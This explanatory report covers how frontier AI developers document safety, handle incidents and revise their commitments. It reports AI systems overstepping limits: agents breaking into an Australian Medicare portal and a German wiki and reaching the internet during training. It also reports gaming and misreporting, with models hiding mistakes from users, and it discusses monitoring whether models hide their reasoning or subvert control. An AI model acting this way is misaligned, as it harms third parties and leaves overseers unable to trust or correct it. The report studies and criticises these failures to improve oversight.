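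Each report includes the evidence on capabilities and behavior, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add relatively little to the risk from rivals' models. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain the comparison and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

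The duty to report on past conduct may be the most useful part. Anthropic must report noteworthy cases in which it departed from the safeguards it had described, and any goals it missed in its published safety plan. It must also review decisions it made between reports to use powerful models internally. A system card covers one launch, so a developer has less occasion to admit there that it broke an earlier promise.

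Anthropic may redact material from the public version for reasons such as obeying the law or protecting intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. Even so, the public version can give the wrong impression, as METR found with the August 2026 report.

### The European Model Report

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model the code covers. OpenAI equates this report with the "transparency report" that California requires developers to publish. OpenAI also publishes details of the assessments in system cards.

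OpenAI's Model Report has a wider scope than its Capabilities Report. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks and weapons, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not track manipulation. OpenAI is still developing its method for assessing manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A report published at launch is therefore likely to contain little evidence about manipulation.

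OpenAI's framework can oblige the company to reassess a model's risks and update the report after events such as a serious incident, further training that changes what the model can do, or a new use or integration that makes the model more dangerous. It sets no deadline for either step.

### Safety cases and the decision to continue training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries where failures can kill people. In a safety case, the author starts with a claim and has to show how the evidence supports it, whereas an ordinary report can list test results without explaining what follows from them. The stated use also matters, because an argument that staff can use a model safely does not show that the public can.

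Apollo's assessment at OpenAI shows how a broad claim can be divided into smaller ones. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will examine these four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not lead models to attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

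The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a search that found no attempts would be much weaker evidence. A safety case should make that kind of dependence obvious, which a list of test results can obscure.

#### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI published its guidelines for training on 28 September, eight days after an agent in a training run reached the internet. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed account of them. The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. The approval process would work like this:

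1. The training team writes the safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
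4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The technical guidelines indicate what evidence a case would need. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognize tests, and set levels of recognition that would block further work. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since training could then teach the model to hide it. OpenAI would also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack its own containment. It would keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, so investigators could check what an agent had done even if it had tried to conceal it.

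The individual vetoes are a stronger check than the one OpenAI's advisory group has over releases. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so OpenAI has proposed a stricter procedure for training a model than for giving it to staff or customers. Everyone with a veto is a senior manager. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would extend the veto power to the board and technical staff.

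Under the guidelines, the senior leader of a run would be directly responsible for its safety case, and safety would count in performance reviews. This would give the leader a reason to prepare a sound case. It could also tempt some leaders to play down an incident, which is one reason auditors and the board's safety committee need access to the underlying evidence.

OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published them. It already had a safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September, but the case relied on a false assumption about containment. A written case shows which assumption failed, and so which other runs may have the same weakness, though it cannot prevent such errors.

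InfoCom reports that under OpenAI's November proposal for agreed capability limits, the criteria for crossing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI chose this focus because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system. One of his objections is that OpenAI tries to list the dangers and deal with each in turn, which offers little protection against a danger nobody has listed. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. This would give investigators more to learn from, since an attempt reveals something about the model whether or not it succeeds.

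### What a good entry contains

The following entry, for an invented model, shows what a reader would need to evaluate a single claim.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without safeguards, the model cannot reliably take over a well-defended company network by itself |
| Test | 40 unpublished practice networks, with five attempts on each |
| Version tested | A near-final version trained not to refuse. Staff repeated the test on 10 networks with the release version and got the same results |
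| Elicitation | The best available agent software and 12 hours per attempt, after specialists had spent three weeks improving the prompts |
| Result | The model took over 3 networks, and a fourth when staff allowed more time |
| Threshold | 8 networks, a number that staff chose before testing |
| Who disagreed | One tester thought 12 hours was too short because some failed attempts were still making progress. Staff extended those attempts to 48 hours, and one succeeded |
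| What would reverse the decision | Success on 8 networks with newer software, or one confirmed attack of this kind by the released model |

The model succeeded on 4 of the 40 networks, half the threshold of 8, but its true success rate could still be above the threshold. If the 40 networks are a random sample of well-defended networks, the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to about 24%, while the threshold is 20%. A reader told only that the model was "below the threshold" would not have enough information to work this out.

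The disagreement is worth including because it changed the result. Outsiders can check the last row months later, when better agent software is available or someone reports an attack. Publishing the whole entry would reveal nothing about how to break into a network.

### How good the published reports are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 indicators to score how much companies disclose about how they built their main model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models in use.

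The fall may have happened partly because the researchers revised the index's indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index measures whether a company discloses information, reassuring or not, so IBM's high score doesn't show that its models are safer than those of a company that scored half as much.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a developer should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how it built and graded the test, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It should also compare the model's performance with a baseline, such as human experts, and explain how the results led to its conclusion.

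The biology results in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra come close to this standard in several respects. The cyber results are harder to judge without thresholds.

A developer can also report its results clearly but draw a conclusion that they don't support. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and concluded that the reports mostly failed to support the companies' claims about dangerous capabilities. Models often did well on the tests, and the companies usually didn't explain why these results still indicated safety.

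This was one critic's reading, and it applies mainly when a developer claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A developer that treats a model as over the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra in biology and cybersecurity, has to show instead that its safeguards are good enough. Red-team results and monitoring data then matter more than capability scores.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 report is stronger evidence that a developer can reach a reasonable conclusion through a weak argument, because METR had seen non-public material and had no reason to exaggerate a danger it considered small.

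### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and published a short one about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental and that it would document the model when it became generally available, but members of the public were already using it. If a developer can call a widely available model experimental, it can postpone documenting it until many people have been exposed to any faults it has.

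OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This reason is stronger if more capable models with published tests are already available, because a weaker model may add little risk, but it still depends on the developer's own classification. OpenAI's framework, which it updated a day after the release, covers every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, so classifying a model as non-frontier can also exempt it from the testing rules.

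xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August, about six weeks later. Safety researchers at rival companies criticized the omission. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but at that point outsiders could not see the results. Testing without publication may still improve a release decision. It just gives the public no way to tell a careful decision from a careless one.

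All three companies have since published reports on time for important releases. In November 2025, Google issued a model card and a separate report on severe risks with Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI issued a card with Grok 4.1. OpenAI published its card for Astra on the day it began releasing the model in September 2026. California now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a company that waited as long as Google or xAI did in 2025 would risk breaking the law.

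Publishing documentation on release day helps customers decide whether to use a model, but it gives outsiders no time to object before the release. Readers also need to check for later changes, such as the correction and appendix OpenAI added to Astra's card.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers can justify withholding working attacks, as in red-teaming, because publishing them could help someone misuse a model. That risk does not justify withholding the model version tested, the time allowed for testing or the threshold. Developers also have reason to keep some test questions private, because the questions would lose their value if later models trained on them. For the few details that are both important and dangerous, a developer can give the full text to an outside reviewer who is allowed to publish a judgment on it.

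Trade secrets are harder to handle because some bear directly on safety. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The three had warned colleagues that new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this.

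A rival would value the details of a new design, but an evaluator might need them to judge whether monitoring will still work. Anthropic withholds its model architectures even from METR. A developer could keep a design secret but publish its effect, such as how often monitors catch misconduct in the new model and in the old one. Outsiders would then have to trust the measurement, unless an evaluator could repeat it inside the company.

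The most serious objection may be that reports become a formality. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, in The News, says that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in the autumn of 2026 because of the company's culture. He thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that more rules would not be enough. His main complaint is that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

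Robinson knew how the company produced these documents, so his view is worth taking seriously, though one departing employee can't show how much the reports influenced each decision. He recommends learning from nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection keep a single mistake from causing a disaster.

Aviation also shows how a safety case can fail. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refueling, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and treated much of the work as paperwork.

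OpenAI's proposed dissent report is a sensible protection against this, because it makes someone responsible for attacking the argument. It will work only if the dissenter has enough time and access, and if managers don't punish people for objections that delay a run. OpenAI could make it easier to check whether the reports work by publishing how many led it to change or stop a training run.

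## Reports from users, staff and outside researchers

A release document records what a developer knew at publication. Afterwards, customers find faults that no test covered, researchers study the model, and employees see what it does inside the company. An agent may also harm people who never chose to use it, such as the owner of a website it breaks into. Reports from all these people can change a decision only if they reach someone with the authority to act.

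### OpenAI's incident process

Suppose a customer complains that a coding agent deleted files outside her project and then told her that everything had gone well. Under the AI Safety Incident Response Plan that OpenAI summarizes in its governance framework, staff would handle her complaint in six steps:

1. **Detection.** The complaint arrives as a support ticket or through a reporting form.
2. **Triage.** Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident.
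3. **Severity.** They rate how serious it is and notify the appropriate teams.
4. **Investigation.** A response team looks for the root cause, the number of people affected and the damage done. It also contains the fault if necessary.
5. **Repair.** Once the investigation is over, OpenAI works on a lasting fix and may review what it should learn.
6. **External reporting.** Staff check whether a law requires a report, or whether contacting someone outside the company is advisable for another reason. Any report to the authorities draws on the investigation and the repair.

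Serious reports can easily be missed during triage. A customer who reports a deletion knows only about that one case, and a support worker may reasonably take it for an ordinary bug. Only OpenAI can find out whether the same thing happened to 500 other people, and it will look only if someone suspects a pattern.

The summary sets no time limit for any step. If no law sets one either, staff can put off telling outsiders for as long as the investigation continues.

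On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a separate process for telling the public about misalignment, which it defines as behavior that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any employee may flag a case. Investigators then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether anyone outside the company was affected, and decide whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation.

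OpenAI's process sets deadlines for simpler cases but not for complex ones, which include those involving third parties, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case. The cases in which outsiders most need prompt notice therefore have no deadline.

OpenAI released six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They describe models that hid mistakes from users, uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them, and wrote instructions for later versions of themselves. OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often such behavior occurs. To judge how selective the reports are, readers would need to know how many cases staff flagged and how many OpenAI decided not to publish.

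### What users can tell a developer

Developers learn from users' complaints, ratings and usage data. A complaint can describe a fault in detail, but writing one takes effort, so many people who encounter a fault don't report it. Ratings take little effort and are plentiful. Usage data can reveal problems that nobody reports, for example when customers keep undoing an agent's work.

A rating measures whether a user liked an answer at the time. Users can't mark down a convincing mistake they haven't noticed, and they may reward a model for agreeing with them, as they did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

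Averages can also hide a rare but serious fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users approve of 80% of the conversations they rate. An update raises approval to 82% in ordinary conversations but goes badly wrong in 1 conversation in 1,000, where approval drops to zero. Overall approval is then:

0.999 × 82% + 0.001 × 0% ≈ 81.9%

The update looks like an improvement, although 1,000 of every million rated conversations went badly wrong. Staff could still find these cases by reading the conversations that users disliked. If the users had been pleased with the bad advice, that search would miss them, and staff would also have to read a sample of the highly rated conversations.

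None of these sources covers harm to people who aren't customers. For example, someone whose server an agent has entered can't submit a rating, and may not know it happened.

### Protection for outside researchers

Researchers who look for faults in a model often have to break the developer's terms of service, for example by trying to obtain harmful answers. The developer might close their accounts or even sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that these risks discourage useful research and proposed two commitments for developers.

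Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbors for researchers. Under the legal one, a developer promises not to sue over research done in good faith and in line with its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical one protects researchers from losing their accounts. Since a developer can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, they suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance. They also called for a transparent process for appealing account suspensions.

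Developers vet researchers mainly because an attacker could claim to be one. But vetting favors researchers backed by an institution, and some of the best at finding flaws work alone. An appeal process helps them more than vetting does, though only after they have lost access. The legal promise binds only the developer that makes it, not a public prosecutor or another company.

Protection is of little use if nobody handles the resulting report. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a scheme with three parts:

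- Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and protect the people who send them.
- A coordination center would pass each report to every company it concerns.

The center matters because an attack on one model often works on others. If a researcher reports the attack to only one developer, the other developers' models remain exposed, but publishing it may help attackers.

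Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI (2025) credits outsiders who find security flaws in its products and assigns the flaws identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions compromises none of these, so a researcher who documented that behavior would need another way to report it.

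Some developers also pay bounties for successful attacks, and Anthropic's draft severity scale would give companies a common way to rate those attacks. These measures mostly concern security and misuse. They don't provide a shared center for reports, so researchers still have to work out which companies to tell.

### What staff know, and whom they can tell

Employees may know about an incident before the public does. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Fortune reported that unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known about the takeover for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published its story in September (Nolan, 2026).

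OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company then promised criteria for reporting unauthorized activity that falls short of a breach. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI also acknowledged that it had to expand its disclosure practices, but said the industry had no clear standard.

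OpenAI published its misalignment framework less than two weeks after confirming the incident. Staff already knew the facts, so press coverage appears to have changed the company's decision. Employees now have a formal right to flag cases for disclosure, but OpenAI still decides whether to publish.

Anthropic has a channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it revised the channel's rules, adding more ways to report and letting employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Informal questions are useful when a policy leaves much to judgment, because an employee may be unsure whether a colleague has broken it and reluctant to make a formal accusation. The channel is not meant for concerns that the policy itself permits something reckless.

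OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* has a wider scope. The concerns it lists include violations of AI safety policy, bribery, harassment, unsafe working conditions and unauthorized disclosure of confidential information, such as media leaks. An employee who told a journalist about the wiki incident could therefore be reported under the same policy that a colleague would use to raise the incident with a manager.

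The policy also treats taking documents outside OpenAI's systems as theft unless the law protects it, so employees need to know what the law protects. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about either of two things:

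- conduct that poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- a violation of the Act

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections leave out many people who might see a problem. An engineer who builds products, for instance, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of conduct that is dangerous but legal. The Act's list of recipients does not include journalists. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

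### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The law limits a developer's discretion over reporting the most serious incidents. The table gives the deadlines for its first report.

| Jurisdiction | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority such as the police |
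| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state government |
| European Union, under the code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Illinois has also passed a bill with a 72-hour deadline, according to CPO Magazine, a trade publication. The European figures come from the code, which is voluntary. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, developers follow their first report with updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This lets them send the first report before they know everything.

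In every case, the deadline depends on what the developer knows. So a company that doesn't look for incidents may have nothing to report, and the law has little effect until someone else discovers one.

The definitions are also narrow. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that exposes government files but injures nobody would probably not qualify.

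### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental model that only OpenAI used broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a health portal run by the Australian government agency Services Australia. The model was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions, and was supposed to use published statistics. It broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency.

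Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament in November, show what happened next. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June, a day later than in American accounts.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
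| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach | 92 |

#### Detection

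The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew of the breach. The company discovered it only because the Hugging Face attack in July led OpenAI to review earlier training and evaluation runs. Services Australia had not noticed anything either. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

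Searching old records for intrusions that nobody noticed at the time is expensive. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said that its review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 dedicated processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review went back to November 2025.

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during tests. Kwon said this had let the company alert the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. That would be much faster than 83 days, though it is one case and rests on OpenAI's account.

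#### Severity and investigation

After recording the breach, OpenAI waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Kwon said it waited because the company wanted to understand more of the facts first and because staff saw the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The email fits his second explanation. OpenAI's security team wrote about a "security vulnerability" and sent the message to an address the public can use to report weaknesses. The team seems to have handled the breach much as it would a flaw in somebody else's software. A technical contact is often the right person to tell about an ordinary flaw, but here OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw to enter a government system, and ministers had to consider whether it had broken the law and what to tell the public.

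OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets the company inform national cybersecurity bodies in some circumstances, even about ordinary flaws. A message to one of these bodies might have reached senior officials sooner than an email to a public inbox did.

The extra month did not produce a reliable account, which weakens the excuse that OpenAI wanted to gather facts first. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) said the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the statement at length. Services Australia needed to know this early because it might have had to replace any credentials the model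 obtained. Both the email and the statement said OpenAI had found no sign of access to individual patients' records.

The delay also left the portal exposed. For 29 days, OpenAI had a record of a way to run commands on a government server without an account, but the people responsible for the server did not know about it. An attacker could have found the same flaw. Services Australia could begin repairs only after it read the email.

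#### External reporting

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they could choose whether to disclose such incidents. Under OpenAI's plan, staff therefore only had to decide whether contacting the government was advisable.

Under a deadline like California's, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

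Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email and several more days to confirm the flaw. The news did not reach the prime minister's office until about 19 September. The agency bears some responsibility for the delay, but OpenAI chose a channel the public uses for routine tips, and the published timeline does not show the company following up during those first days.

Weak monitoring therefore caused the longest delay, but OpenAI's decision about whom to tell and when was the more serious failure. In June, the company didn't know that its model had entered the portal. From August, it knew but still treated notifying the owner as not urgent. Staff apparently misjudged how serious the incident was when they classed it as technical, which led to the late, misdirected email.

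#### What changed afterwards

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI's response was "not good enough". He said the company would now notify affected organizations even before it fully understood an incident, then work through the facts with them.

Nine days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described a looser practice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that he promised to contact affected organizations immediately once OpenAI was confident it had identified an incident, but did not commit to a deadline. Waiting for confidence allows the kind of delay Kwon had apologized for. Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. A short first notice with later corrections, as in the European code, would meet both demands.

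Australia has since decided to make reporting compulsory. The planned rules would cover cyber incidents and AI systems departing from their intended behavior, including many events that California's definition leaves out. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the reporting deadline is still unclear, but that companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties. That protection may matter as much as the deadline, because a developer that expects a fine for every incident it finds has less reason to search its old records.

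## What holds developers to their rules: company policy, law and government power

Few laws have dictated developers' safety rules, just as no Australian law required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. The companies wrote the rules themselves and can rewrite them. Laws in Europe and some American states now limit that freedom, mostly by requiring developers to publish a policy and follow it, but few of these laws let an official stop a model.

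### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched each level of capability with a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set of protections in place before a model needed them. Anthropic presented this as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

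The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains this promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the old and new texts for GovAI, a research organization. They explain that Anthropic now separates the commitments it will keep regardless of what its rivals do from those it only recommends to the whole industry.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
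|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | Anthropic would pause, subject to an exception for rivals' conduct | Anthropic makes no promise to pause, but explains its decisions in Risk Reports |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Anthropic would need this at a later capability level | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to show how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level | The threshold is higher, and Anthropic promises only to pursue its own published goals |
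| Future capability levels | The policy specified protections two levels ahead | The policy specifies protections one level ahead |

The rewrite kept Anthropic's existing protections and mainly weakened its future obligations. For models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the company still promises filters, access controls and security at the ASL-3 level, regardless of what its rivals do. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this doesn't oblige it to do so.

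Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable" rather than hard commitments. By April it had met two of them, which were to launch ambitious research projects, including work on security, and to write an internal report on how keeping data for longer or shorter periods could improve its safeguards. This shows that the company is carrying out the work it planned, but not yet that its models are safer.

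#### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. If one company pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue, it falls behind and less careful companies set the pace of development. Anthropic thinks that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 supports this argument. On 10 February, the company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold.

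Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it didn't use the doubtful finding to avoid the work. But it dropped the requirement just before it would have applied. The rule may have become unworkable, as Anthropic argues, but a company that simply found it inconvenient would also have had reason to drop it then.

#### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause. Breaking that public promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. An actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments and rivals. A Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges a high risk and justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may now feel free to weaken their own promises without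 adopting any of its new reporting.

Many people had also believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did little to correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was dropping this implied commitment. People who relied on that promise now have less reason to rely on the ones that replaced it.

After studying the new policy, Williams and Freund viewed it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use its exception, or drop the promise openly and report more. They preferred the last because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to understate how much risk it was adding.

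This reasoning assumes that Anthropic would never have paused for long. Both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some work later in 2026, so it was plausible that a company would stop on its own. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, whereas protecting model weights from a state's hackers could take years.

Anthropic argues that no company can stay careful if its competitors are not. Williams and Freund's most persuasive criticism is that Anthropic should therefore push hard for regulation that binds all developers, and in March 2026 they thought its efforts fell short. Amodei has since called for governments to have the power to block models, which answers much of the criticism. Anthropic could still promise more by itself. Williams and Freund suggested minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

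### Clauses tied to competitors

Anthropic's old promise to pause was always conditional, because its policy included an exception based on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause.

| Policy | What a rival does | What the developer may or will do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Develops AI so recklessly that catastrophe is close | Loosen its restrictions | There must be an extreme emergency |
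| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Lower its protections | It must put serious effort into persuading the US government to act |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards | It must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
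| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Adopts more effective protections | Make a significant effort to match them | The cost must be comparable |

OpenAI's clause was stricter than the one Anthropic had at the time. OpenAI has to wait until a rival releases a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a prediction. OpenAI also has to announce the change.

The other two conditions offer less protection. OpenAI decides for itself whether it would be adding meaningful risk, and a company can easily be more protective than a rival that has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the number of dangerous models on the market grows, because each new one adds less to the total. A series of small reductions in safeguards by several companies could leave everyone much less safe, even if each company could defend its own reduction.

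Anthropic's present policy works in the opposite direction. It starts with a lower level of protection and raises it if others do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Both policies are conditional, but the starting point can still affect the result. Two developers that start with strong safeguards and weaken them only if the other does can both keep them strong, whereas two that start with weak safeguards and wait for the other to improve can both stay weak.

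### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, after the policy's first year, and listed four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced some of the tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.
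- In one field, the tests were not designed to give the required margin of safety, which was meant to provide a warning well before more training made a model dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls had posed minimal risk. It began systematically tracking gaps in elicitation, but dealt with some of the others by changing the rule. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. It also noted in the new policy that its methods couldn't yet predict the safety margin with confidence.

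Few companies publish such a list, and these failures look minor. But Anthropic itself found them, judged how serious they were and decided what to do. An outsider can't tell from the list whether the review missed anything.

A requirement gives outsiders little assurance if the company can narrow it shortly before it applies. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic called the amendment minor, and the new wording may have described more honestly what the company could achieve.

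In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including promises to test their models and protect the weights. In a broader study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide they had developed to assess the public record of 16 companies that had signed.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI did best, with 83%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

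The study measured what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies also have good reason to keep some details of their security private. But two years after the promises, the public often had no way to tell whether a company had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making a commitment also disclose how they are meeting it, in a form others can verify.

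### What the law adds

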